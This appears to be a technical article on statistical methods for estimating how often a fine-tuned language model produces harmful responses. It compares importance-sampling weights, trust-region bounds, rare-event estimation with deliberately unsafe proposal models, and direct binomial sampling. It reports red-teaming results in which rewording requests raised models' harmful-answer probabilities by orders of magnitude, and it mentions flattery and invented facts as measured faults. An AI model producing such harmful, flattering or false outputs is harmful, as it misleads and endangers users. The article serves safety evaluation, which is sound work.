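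The cap does not bias the estimate when fine-tuning reduces harm in the running example. If the risky token's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.05, its ratio is 0.5 and the safe token's is 1.06. Both are below the cap of 1.2, so the estimate's expected value is the true rate, 0.0025. A developer who tested the method on a safety fine-tune like this one would find nothing wrong with it and might then trust it on a model that had become more harmful.

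Self-normalised estimates can also be too high. If the reference's risky-token probability were 0.5 and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.2, the safe token's ratio would be 1.6 and the cap would apply. The self-normalised estimate would be 0.0625 instead of 0.04, because capping pulls it towards the reference's harm rate of 0.25. On average, the plain estimate is never too high, because capping never raises a weight.

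Some training methods set extreme ratios to zero, which is called masking. Huang and colleagues describe some versions that mask individual tokens and others that mask whole responses. If an evaluator in the example replaced every token ratio outside 0.8–1.2 with zero and then multiplied all the ratios in each response, any response with a risky token would have a weight of zero. The estimated harm rate would then be zero, however many harmful responses the judge had found.

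### Adding the ratios instead of multiplying them

Algebra allows us to write the exact weight as a sum over positions:

w − 1 = Σ (ρₜ − 1) × (product of all ratios after position t)

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual training objective sets the product of later ratios to 1. This leaves the additive weight:

additive weight = 1 + Σ (ρₜ − 1)

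*VESPO* gets the same terms by expanding the product around 1. The expansion has a term for each single deviation ρₜ − 1, each product of two deviations, each product of three, and so on. The additive weight keeps only the single-deviation terms.

The average of ρₜ × h over the reference model's responses is the harm rate that would result if the fine-tuned model chose the token at position t and the reference model chose every other token. So the additive estimate is the reference model's harm rate plus the sum, over all positions, of the change in harm rate from using the fine-tuned model at that position alone.

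In the example, letting the fine-tuned model choose only the first token raises the harm rate from 0.01 to 0.02, and so does letting it choose only the second. The later tokens make no difference, so the additive estimate is 0.03 at any length. The remaining 0.01 comes from changing both tokens together. Qi and colleagues give the exact formula for this missing part:

additive estimate − H(π) = E_π₀[ h × Σ (ρₜ − 1) × (1 − product of later ratios) ]

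For two tokens the right-hand side is 0.01 × (2 − 1) × (1 − 2) = −0.01, as expected.

Adding the ratios solves the variance problem. The variance times n is 0.20 at 100 tokens and 0.64 at 500, so each extra token adds only about 0.001. But the weights can be negative: a 100-token response with no risky tokens has an additive weight of about −10, and more than a fifth of the harmful 100-token responses have negative weights. Sampling one of those harmful responses lowers the estimated harm rate, and a small batch can give an estimate below zero.

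An evaluator could also include pairs of deviations. The estimate then has an expected value of exactly 0.04, with a variance of about 1.7/n at 100 tokens, because harm in the example depends on only two tokens. For the earlier judge, which marks a 500-token response as harmful if it has at least 92 risky tokens, the additive estimate is below one in a million even with unlimited data, though the true rate is about 83%. This harm depends on dozens of tokens changing together, and swapping them one at a time hardly ever produces it.

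The additive estimate can also be too high. If the judge marked only "risky, safe" as harmful, the additive weight would be 1.89 instead of 1.78, and the estimate would be 0.17 instead of the true 0.16.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning, uses the additive form and also clips the ratios, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. In the example, copying both steps into an evaluation gives an estimated harm rate of −0.064 at 100 tokens, which is impossible because a rate can't be negative. This happens because a clipped risky token contributes +0.2 and a safe one −0.11, so each token that has no effect on harm subtracts 0.08 on average.

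Han and Hu identify a related problem in training, where truncating or clipping the ratios means that adding a constant to every reward changes the expected gradient, which it shouldn't. One of their remedies is to subtract the average weighted term at each position. The equivalent here is to subtract the average clipped ratio, 0.92, instead of 1 in the additive weight. This removes the dependence on length and gives an estimate of 0.0156, still less than half the true harm rate.

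### Taking the geometric mean over the response

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, w^(1/T). This is meant to reduce variance and keep the weights of short and long responses in the same numerical range, so that one clipping range suits both. Zhang and colleagues note that w^(1/T) is still a biased importance-sampling correction.

*VESPO* shows that the geometric mean corresponds to a model that writes each response with probability proportional to

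π₀^(1 − 1/T) × π^(1/T)

For two tokens, this is halfway between the two models on a logarithmic scale, but for 100 tokens it is 99% of the way to the reference model. As responses get longer, all the weights approach the same constant, about 0.96 in the example, so the evaluator is essentially measuring the reference model's own harm rate.

This is hard to detect from the weights. For 10,000 responses of 100 tokens, the average weight is 0.96 and the effective sample size is above 9,990. Both numbers look excellent only because the weights contain almost no information about fine-tuning.

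The geometric mean can also give the same weight to responses whose exact weights are very different. Two risky tokens in a row and 100 in a row both get a weight of 2, although their exact weights are 4 and about 10³⁰. *VESPO* proves this for any responses with the same average log ratio but different lengths.

GSPO clips these weights too. *VESPO* uses GSPO's published clipping range, 0.9997 to 1.0004, in its comparisons. If an evaluator clipped the weights at both ends of that range, the plain estimate could differ from the reference's measured harm rate by at most 0.04% of that rate.

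*VESPO* proposes a different weight, which uses the whole product without taking a root:

φ(w) = w^c₁ × exp(c₂ × (1 − w))

It uses c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3 for responses that scored better than average, and swaps the two values for those that scored worse. The weight peaks at w = 0.67 with the first setting and at w = 1.5 with the second, then falls towards zero. For the harmful two-token response, where w = 4, the weight is 0.002 with the first setting and 0.16 with the second. The formula gives little weight to responses that fine-tuning made much more likely, so the plain harm estimates would be only 0.00002 and 0.0016.

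### Why these weights can still train a model

These substitutes work well in training. *VESPO* reports tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, with each batch of responses split across eight successive updates. The model averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks when trained with VESPO's weight, compared with 59.1% with GSPO and 57.0% with GRPO, a common variant of PPO. However, the same weight would understate harm by a factor of 25 or more in the example.

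A training step only needs a direction for changing the model. Qi and colleagues describe the additive objective as a first-order approximation, which has the same value and gradient as the true objective when the two models are identical. Han and Hu explain that if the new model stays close enough to the old one, improving this approximation also improves the true objective. The updated model then generates new responses, so later steps can correct an error in the size of the last one. Researchers also measure the trained model's accuracy by running it, without using the weights. An evaluator who uses the weights to estimate harm has no later step to correct an error, and has to compare the estimate itself with a threshold.

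Training objectives can even contain large constants that would ruin a measurement. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) approximates an average reward under one model by the average of the reward times the sum of the token ratios. It then proves a result by assuming that token-level importance sampling is unbiased. In the 100-token example, that sum would give a harm rate of 0.01 × (2 + 2 + 98) = 1.02, or 102%. The excess over the additive estimate doesn't depend on the new model, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The paper's method still outperformed GRPO by about 20% on average across seven benchmarks.

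Bias can harm training too. When *VESPO* divided the log of its weight by the response length, as GSPO does, training collapsed at around step 350. The paper attributes this to longer responses dominating the gradient and pushing the model towards ever longer outputs.

### Whether these estimates can carry a guarantee

Like truncated whole weights, capped ratios can give a valid upper limit on harm if the evaluator applies them to harmless responses. But the ceiling removes weight at every token, so the limit loosens as responses get longer. In the example with a ceiling of 1.2, even with unlimited data, the limit is 0.17 for two-token responses, 0.57 for ten tokens and 0.9998 for 100. Truncating the whole weight once, at a value of 100, keeps more than half of the fine-tuned model's probability even for 100-token responses. Self-normalising the capped weights would raise them again and invalidate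 the guarantee.

The geometric mean can't be used this way because it is larger than w whenever w is below 1, so it can give harmless responses too much weight.

A confidence limit on the additive average doesn't cover the true harm rate either. With a million judged reference responses of 100 tokens each, the empirical Bernstein limit in the example would be about 0.032, which is above the additive average of 0.03 but below the true rate of 0.04. The evaluator would also have to add an allowance for the ratios that the additive form leaves out.

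Training researchers have derived such allowances, called trust-region bounds because they apply when the new model stays in a region around the old one. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outcomes. Let ε be the largest total variation between the two models' next-token probabilities after any possible prefix. For a verdict between 0 and 1,

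|H(π) − additive estimate| ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε²

The additive form is therefore accurate when Tε is small, meaning the two models would rarely choose a different token anywhere in the response. In the example, ε is 0.1, so the bound for two tokens is 0.04, four times the actual error of 0.01. For 100 tokens the bound is 198, which is useless because a harm rate can't exceed 1.

A simpler bound, which needs no importance weights, is that the harm rate can change by at most Tε, because the two models' distributions over whole responses differ by at most that much. The additive bound is smaller than Tε only if (T − 1)ε is below one half. For 500-token responses, this means ε must be below about 0.001, and getting the additive bound's allowance down to 0.005 requires an ε of 0.0001.

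Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly the standard bound becomes useless. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, it allows an error of 1,677 on a reward that cannot exceed 1. They derive several tighter bounds, some growing with T^1.5 and some with T, where T is the number of tokens. The best of these gives 8.2 in the same example, or 4.1 if the total variation between the two models' whole responses is also known. The 4.1 figure assumes a total variation of 0.05, which means the harm rates can't differ by more than 0.05. The bound is therefore about 80 times the largest possible change in the harm rate.

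The maximum ε also cannot be measured from a sample, since it covers prefixes that the sample doesn't contain. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a small average divergence doesn't limit the maximum. In their example, the models differ greatly in a single context that the old model almost never reaches. A fine-tuned model that becomes harmful after one rare phrase would be such a case. They add that masking individual tokens doesn't restore the guarantee, because it doesn't change how much the two models differ. They propose dropping every response in which any token's divergence exceeds a threshold. In a harm evaluation, this would count the dropped responses as harmless.

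Qi and colleagues prove a second bound, which limits the additive estimate's error to 4D. Here D is the total variation summed over the positions in a response and averaged over the reference's responses. An evaluator can estimate D without a judge by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities. The harm rate itself cannot change by more than D, so H(π₀) + D is always a tighter limit than the additive estimate plus 4D.

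That simpler limit is valid if the evaluator also allows for sampling error in both terms, but it is rarely useful. To show that harm has risen by at most 0.01 on 500-token responses, the total variation would have to average no more than 0.00002 per token. Numerical differences between engines can be far larger. An error of 0.7% in each token's ratio, which could explain the effective sample sizes in Huang and colleagues' tool-use runs, corresponds to a total variation of about 0.003 per token. This adds up to about 1.4 over 500 tokens, so the limit would be uninformative even for an exact copy of the reference model.

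## Rare harms and the choice of which model to sample from

The fine-tuned model in the running example has a harm rate of 4%, but a developer may care about harms that occur once in 10,000 responses or less often. For harms this rare, the estimate's error must be small relative to the true rate, not just in absolute terms. The number of responses needed to achieve this depends heavily on which model generated them.

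The model we sample from doesn't have to be the reference model. In statistics, the proposal model (q) supplies the samples, and the target model (π) is the one whose harm rate we want to estimate. So far, the reference model has been the proposal and the fine-tuned model the target.

### The sample size for a rare harm

The general rule, that importance sampling needs about exp(L) responses, compares everything the target writes with what the proposal writes. Theorem 1.3 of Chatterjee and Diaconis replaces L with a divergence that involves only the target's harmful responses. Let π_harm be the distribution of the target's responses once the harmless ones are removed, so that π_harm = π/H(π) for any harmful response. Then

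L_harm = average of log(π_harm / q) over the target's harmful responses

Write v for the ratio π_harm/q. The probabilities on the right-hand sides below are again over the target's harmful responses. For a sample of n = exp(L_harm + t), with t ≥ 0,

average of |plain estimate / H(π) − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log v > L_harm + t/2)

For a smaller sample of n = exp(L_harm − t), and any a between 0 and 1,

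P(plain estimate / H(π) ≥ a) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log v ≤ L_harm − t/2) / a

When log v stays close to its average, about exp(L_harm) responses are therefore necessary and sufficient to estimate the harm rate. With far fewer, the estimate will probably be a small fraction of the true rate.

A good proposal can make L_harm very small. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider 100 tosses of a fair coin and the chance of at least 90 heads, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose we instead toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and reweight the results. Direct calculation gives L_harm ≈ 1.6, so the estimate starts to work at around five runs of 100 tosses. (The paper prints a probability near 10⁻⁴⁵ and a sample size of about 10²⁸. These can't be right, since no sequence of 100 fair tosses has a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.)

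### When a proposal beats fresh sampling

Two separate things make L_harm large. The proposal may rarely be harmful, or it may be harmful in different ways from the target. To separate them, let q_harm be the distribution of the proposal's harmful responses. For a harmful response, q = H(q) × q_harm, so

log(π_harm / q) = log(1/H(q)) + log(π_harm / q_harm)

Averaging over the target's harmful responses gives

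L_harm = log(1/H(q)) + K

where K is the KL divergence of the target's harmful responses from the proposal's. K also covers differences in which prompts lead to harm, because each draw is a prompt together with its response.

With fresh sampling, the proposal is the target itself. K is then zero, and L_harm is log(1/H(π)), which corresponds to one expected harmful response in the sample. Another proposal needs fewer responses only if log(1/H(q)) + K is smaller than log(1/H(π)), or

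K < log( H(q) / H(π) )

K is never negative, so a proposal that is no more harmful than the target cannot win. This rules out the reference model whenever fine-tuning has increased harm, which is the outcome the developer is most anxious to detect. In the two-token example, the only harmful response is "risky, risky", so K = 0, but the reference still needs about 100 responses where fresh sampling needs 25. (For a very light fine-tune, reweighting can still be the cheaper way to estimate the change in harm, because most of the noise cancels in the difference.)

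The variance leads to almost the same test. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the plain estimate into a part due to the scarcity of harmful responses and a part due to uneven weights among them:

variance = (H(π)²/n) × [ (1 − H(q))/H(q) + χ²/H(q) ]

Here χ² is the chi-square divergence of the target's harmful responses from the proposal's. For fresh sampling, the bracket is (1 − H(π))/H(π). Comparing the two shows that the proposal has the lower variance exactly when

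log(1 + χ²) < log( H(q) / H(π) )

The left-hand side is never smaller than K, so this test is stricter, though the gap can be modest. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) analysed rare events in physical systems with a little random noise. It found that, as the noise shrank, the sample sizes given by the variance and by the KL divergence grew at the same rate.

### When fine-tuning has reduced harm

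Suppose safety training cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.01%. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so reference responses can be more useful than the same number of fresh ones if K is below 4.6 nats. At K = 0, about 100 reference responses would be as useful as 10,000 fresh ones. The number needed would rise to about 2,000 at K = 3 and 2.2 million at K = 10.

The 4.6-nat limit on K applies to the whole response. The running example has these same harm rates if fine-tuning instead lowers the risky token's probability from 0.1 to 0.01. For two-token responses, K is zero and the reference is much the better model to sample from. But each further token adds 0.071 nats to K, even though it doesn't affect harm, and the advantage is gone once responses are longer than 66 tokens (55 by the variance test). At 500 tokens, K is about 35.5, and the estimate would need more than 10¹⁷ responses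 from the reference. An evaluator who knew that only the first two tokens mattered could drop the other tokens' ratios, but this isn't possible when a judge reads the whole response.

Safety training can also change the kind of harm that remains. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses are harmful. Nearly all of these are blunt compliance with dangerous requests, but one in a thousand is subtler, such as bad medical advice in a confident tone, so the subtle kind appears once in 100,000 responses. Fine-tuning eliminates the blunt kind and makes the subtle kind ten times as common, so the overall harm rate falls to 0.01%. All of the remaining harm is of a kind that makes up a thousandth of the reference's harm, so K is at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and fresh sampling is better. A batch of 10,000 reference responses would contain about 100 harmful ones, but about 90% of such batches would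 contain none of the subtle kind, and the plain estimate from those batches would be zero.

K is hard to know in advance. Measuring it directly requires harmful responses from the fine-tuned model, and anyone who has sampled enough to collect those already has an estimate of the harm rate. Measuring it from the proposal's responses is unreliable because the responses with the largest weights are missing. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy proposal that concentrates on one side of the harmful region. Most batches missed the other side, so the estimates of χ² were far too low.

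### When fine-tuning has created the harm

Suppose the reference model gives a certain harmful response once in 100 million times, and the fine-tuned model gives it once in 100. The two models otherwise behave alike and are harmless. This is a more extreme version of the earlier rare harm that passed every check on the weights. A sample of a million reference responses has a 99% chance of containing no example of the harmful response, in which case the plain estimate and its estimated variance are both zero. A developer who judged 300 of the fine-tuned model's responses would have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

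In the other 1% of batches, the harmful response usually appears once, with a weight of a million, and the estimated harm rate is 100%. L is again too small to indicate a problem, at 0.13 nats, but L_harm is 18.4, and exp(18.4) is about 100 million.

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, the average of n ordinary samples is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The problem is worse when the responses come from the reference model, because whether the harm appears in the sample then depends on its probability under that model. An average of zero can't distinguish a fine-tuned model that never produces the harm from one that produces it in one of every hundred responses.

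The table compares these cases with a proposal deliberately made more harmful than the target. The last two columns give how many responses each method needs before it starts to work, and the proposal's figure assumes the best case, K = 0.

| Case | Proposal's harm rate | Target's harm rate | K must be below | Proposal | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tune | 1% | 0.01% | 4.6 nats | 100 | 10,000 |
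| Running example | 1% | 4% | impossible | 100 | 25 |
| New harm | 0.000001% | 1% | impossible | 100 million | 100 |
| Deliberately unsafe proposal | 50% | 0.01% | 8.5 nats | 2 | 10,000 |

### Sampling from a less safe version of the target

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target does. Every response would then have the weight H(π), so a single response would give H(π) exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing which responses are harmful and how likely they are, but an approximation may be good enough.

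Angell, Singhal and colleagues (ICML, 2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, approximate it with a less safe version of the target model. They estimate the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt at a time, using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without any tricks for getting round a model's refusals. A classifier trained for the benchmark scores each response from 0 to 1, and a response counts as harmful if it scores at least 0.75.

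They first showed that such responses are often rare but seldom impossible. For five models with safety training, they compared a single response, built from the likeliest token at every step, with 10,000 random ones at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
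| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in smaller samples, but to more requests once the sample passed 1,000 responses per request.

In the main experiment, Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose one unsafe proposal for each target. They then drew 1,000 responses per request from the proposal, reweighted them, and compared the resulting estimate with the harmful share of 10,000 responses from the target. The two estimates were close for most requests. Angell and colleagues claim that their method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 responses drawn directly from the target would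 include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

Tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also covered two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, with 20 harmless questions for each fault. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size. The advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The claimed 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples is much smaller than in the table's best case. If a proposal is harmful half the time and the target once in 10,000, K = 0 would mean a 5,000-fold reduction. A 10- to 20-fold reduction implies that K is roughly 5.5 to 6.2 nats, so most of the potential gain is lost because the two models' harmful responses differ. The claimed figure also excludes the work of choosing the proposal.

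### Why the weights stay usable

The responses in these tests are ordinary answers a few hundred tokens long, and multiplying that many token ratios would normally make their weights useless. Angell and colleagues avoid this by sampling only the opening of each response from the unsafe model and the rest from the target. After the switch, the target's probabilities are in both the numerator and the denominator, so every later ratio is exactly 1. If the switch comes after ten tokens, the weight is a product of ten ratios, however long the response is.

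This approach suits harms that depend on how a response begins, such as whether the model refuses. It would help less when a response starts harmlessly and becomes harmful after several paragraphs, because the target model would have to produce that change by itself, which would be as rare as usual.

The second safeguard is to mix some of the target into the unsafe model. At each step before the switch, the next token comes from the target with probability α and from the unsafe model otherwise. The mixture's probability for any token is at least α times the target's, so no token ratio can exceed 1/α. With α = ½, the weight after five mixed tokens is at most 2⁵ = 32. After 500 tokens the limit would be 2⁵⁰⁰, so mixing token by token gives useful protection only with an early switch.

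Neither safeguard can be applied to responses that a developer already has, because the reference model wrote them in full and a switch to another model after the tenth token has to happen during sampling. The method of Angell and colleagues uses the same weights as off-policy evaluation, but it requires new responses, new judgements and access to the target's internals. When harm is rare, it reduces the number of responses needed.

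### Mixing old responses with fresh ones

A different kind of mixture does let a developer use old responses safely. Instead of mixing at every token, the evaluator takes a share α of whole responses from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the reference. The weight of a response is then

π / (απ + (1 − α)π₀) ≤ 1/α

and this limit holds at any length. Angell and colleagues credit the idea of mixture proposals to earlier work by Hesterberg and by Owen and Zhou.

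No weight exceeds 1/α, so the variance of the plain estimate is at most H(π)/(αn). With α = ½ and a rare harm, the evaluator needs at most about twice as many responses in total as sampling only fresh responses would require. The old half can help, but in the worst case it adds almost nothing, because the fresh half would have been enough on its own.

In the two-token safety example, where harm fell from 1% to 0.01%, combining 10,000 old responses from the reference model with 10,000 fresh ones from the fine-tuned model gives about 101 harmful responses, each with a weight of about 0.02. This is enough to estimate the harm rate to within about 10%, whereas the fresh responses alone would include one harmful response on average. In the 500-token running example, typical reference responses have weights near zero and fresh ones have weights near 2, so the estimate is practically the harm rate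 among the fresh responses. Where fine-tuning created a new harm, each fresh example of it has a weight of about 2 instead of a million, and L_harm falls from 18.4 to 5.3.

The ceiling on the weights also makes guarantees easier to obtain. At 500 tokens, the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein limits were useless because a weight could reach 2⁵⁰⁰. With α = ½, no weight can exceed 2, so even without truncating any weights, the range term in the Bernstein limit is below 0.001 for a combined sample of 20,000.

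### Estimates that nobody can check

Direct sampling can confirm Angell and colleagues' estimates only where harm is not too rare. Their comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful response in 10,000 direct samples. For Phi-4, this removes about 228 of the 313 requests, the ones with the rarest harm. The remaining direct estimates are also rough. For example, ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

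Some published estimates are far too small to check by direct sampling. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response is 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, it would take about 200 billion samples to see one harmful response.

An estimate this low may mean that the target really is that safe. It may also mean that the proposal produced harmful responses of a kind the target almost never produces, and missed the kind the target does produce. In both cases the sampled harmful responses have tiny weights, so the estimate is close to zero. Yang and colleagues call the second case under-coverage, and warn that an evaluator cannot confirm from the observed weights that the sample covers every path to the harm.

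Their own tests use more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. The proposals were altered copies of two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depended on whether particular tokens appeared, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, they report using on average more than 800 times less compute than direct sampling, including the compute for making the proposal. Importance sampling can therefore work for events this rare. But with 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of roughly 16. A developer might accept that error for a harm with a probability of one in a billion, but probably not for one near the release threshold. The presence of a token is also a much simpler property than a judge's opinion of a whole answer.

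Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes, and reweighting carries those mistakes into the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a true harm rate of 10⁻⁶ will look about a hundred times higher. They tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. The paper also gives untested formulas for conversations and reasoning models, both of which add tokens to the response.

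Harm probabilities also depend heavily on how a request is worded, and they shifted by several orders of magnitude when Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. For Phi-4, the most harmful rewording of the request about gender has an estimated harm probability of 0.0015, which is 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. Direct sampling supports the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 5% of the original requests and 31% of the most harmful rewordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to H(π), which averages over all the prompts users might send.

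### Rare harms without a proposal

Another approach samples only from the target but concentrates on responses that seem likely to become harmful. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses at once, with equal weights that add up to 1. At intervals they pause, group the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to become harmful, and give every group the same number of continuations. The continuations in a group share its weight, so each group's total weight stays the same.

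Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look harmless and two look suspicious. After one reallocation, there are 50 of each. Each suspicious response now has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, down from 0.01, so the sample can represent much smaller probabilities. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that the judge marks as harmful.

The target generates every token, so there are no probability ratios between two models to multiply. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, and poor grouping only makes it noisier. They also point out that if the definition of harm changes, the same responses still give an unbiased estimate, while a proposal built for the old definition may rarely generate responses that are harmful under the new one.

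### Related work on different probabilities

Two other papers on rare behaviour estimate something other than a harm rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the worst prompt is to lead to harm when a model receives many more prompts than its developer tested. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to harm half the time and the others never do, the harm rate is 0.00005, but the worst prompt's probability of harm is 0.5.

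Jones and colleagues take the ten test prompts with the highest harm probabilities, fit a line to how those probabilities rise with the number of prompts, and extend the line. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for harm, which leaves out outputs that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate the real probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues present their method as a way to do this.

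Wu and Hilton made the input random and the model deterministic. They drew strings of tokens from simple distributions and estimated how often a small model, with one to four layers, ranked a chosen token as the most likely to come next. They ran the model on about 4 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling generally did best, ahead of methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both did better than direct sampling.

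The weights in that work compare two distributions of inputs, so the results don't test reweighting one model's responses to represent another's. But the same weakness appears there, as Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling will probably fail to give a positive estimate if it is hard to find any input that produces the behaviour. They studied extrapolation because it might still work when no such input is found.

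## Sampling the fine-tuned model directly

A developer who can run the fine-tuned model doesn't need importance weights. The developer draws n prompts independently, samples one response to each from the model, and has the judge mark each response as harmful (1) or not (0). Each verdict is 1 with probability H(π), so the number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution, whatever the length of the responses or the KL divergence from the reference. The method doesn't use token probabilities, so there are no weights for numerical differences between engines to distort. The developer only has to sample with the settings that users will get.

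### What a sample without harm proves

If the harm rate is H, the chance that all n responses are harmless is (1 − H)ⁿ. After a sample with no harm, the high-confidence upper limit is the rate at which this chance equals δ:

U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For δ = 0.05, U is close to 3/n. It falls below 1% once n exceeds ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07, so if 299 sampled responses are all harmless, the harm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. At L = 10, the repaired off-policy limit needed about 19 million judged reference responses just to reduce its range term to 0.01.

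Lower limits need proportionally more responses: 2,995 for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A popular model may need limits that low. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day. With a harm rate just under 1%, it would produce nearly 10,000 harmful responses daily. If the judge catches only half of harmful responses, 299 responses with none flagged show only that the true rate is below 2%.

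A model has a good chance of producing 299 harmless responses in a row only if its true harm rate is well below 1%. The probability is 74% at a harm rate of 0.1% and 22% at 0.5%. A developer who expects some harmful responses should plan a larger sample that allows for them.

### When some responses are harmful

The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the same reasoning to any count. If k of n responses are harmful, U is the harm rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer harmful responses with probability δ:

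Σ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i responses out of n. U is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which statistical software can compute directly. The table shows how many responses the developer needs for a limit below 1%, and how often a model with a true harm rate of 0.5% would pass.

| Harmful responses allowed | Responses needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
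|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

The developer must choose a row before looking at the verdicts. Suppose a developer plans for 299 responses, finds one harmful, and extends the sample to 473, hoping to find no more. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Mineiro's limits allow such extensions because they hold at every sample size at once.

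In the running example with 500-token responses, 1,000 fresh responses from the fine-tuned model would typically contain 40 harmful ones. The 95% limit is then 0.052, just above the true rate of 0.04. The repaired limit from 10,000 reference responses of that length was at least 0.994 in a typical batch.

Some evaluators instead use a normal approximation, similar to the Student's t limit. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson score interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval over Clopper–Pearson, which they find wider than necessary.

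That advice suits someone who wants good average coverage over all possible rates, but a limit on rare harm has to hold whatever the true rate is. The one-sided Wilson limit drops below 1% after only 268 harmless responses, and a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% produces 268 harmless responses in a row 6.8% of the time. The Bayesian limit with a uniform prior drops below 1% after 298 harmless responses, one fewer than Clopper–Pearson requires.

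### Several responses to the same prompt

The binomial calculation assumes a new prompt for every response. Developers often draw several responses per prompt, and these tend to be harmful or harmless together.

Suppose 2% of prompts lead to harm half the time and the rest never do, so the harm rate is 1%. A developer draws 100 prompts and samples ten responses to each. The correlation between verdicts on the same prompt is about 0.495, so the 1,000 responses estimate the harm rate only as precisely as about 183 independent responses would (1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.495)). If the developer treats all 1,000 as independent, the 95% upper confidence limit will fall below the true rate of 1% whenever four or fewer responses are harmful, which happens in about 24% of such tests.

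A common correction is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of responses to the same prompt. Like the ordinary standard error, it is zero when no response is harmful. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the clustered standard error also fell short of their stated coverage on small datasets.

The simplest solution is to use one response per prompt, since logged prompts are usually plentiful. If prompts are scarce, the developer can average the verdicts for each prompt and treat the average as one observation between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound then apply, with b = 1 and n equal to the number of prompts. If every response to 100 prompts is harmless, the valid limit is about 3%, whether the developer drew one response per prompt or ten.

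### Testing for "no worse than the reference" on shared prompts

The developer compares the two models by giving both the same prompts and judging whether one response from each is harmful. Prompts where both responses get the same verdict don't help determine which model is more harmful. Let a be the number of prompts where only the fine-tuned model's response is harmful, and b the number where only the reference model's is. If the two models have equal harm rates, each of these a + b prompts is equally likely to count toward a or b, so a has the same distribution as the number of heads in a + b fair coin tosses.

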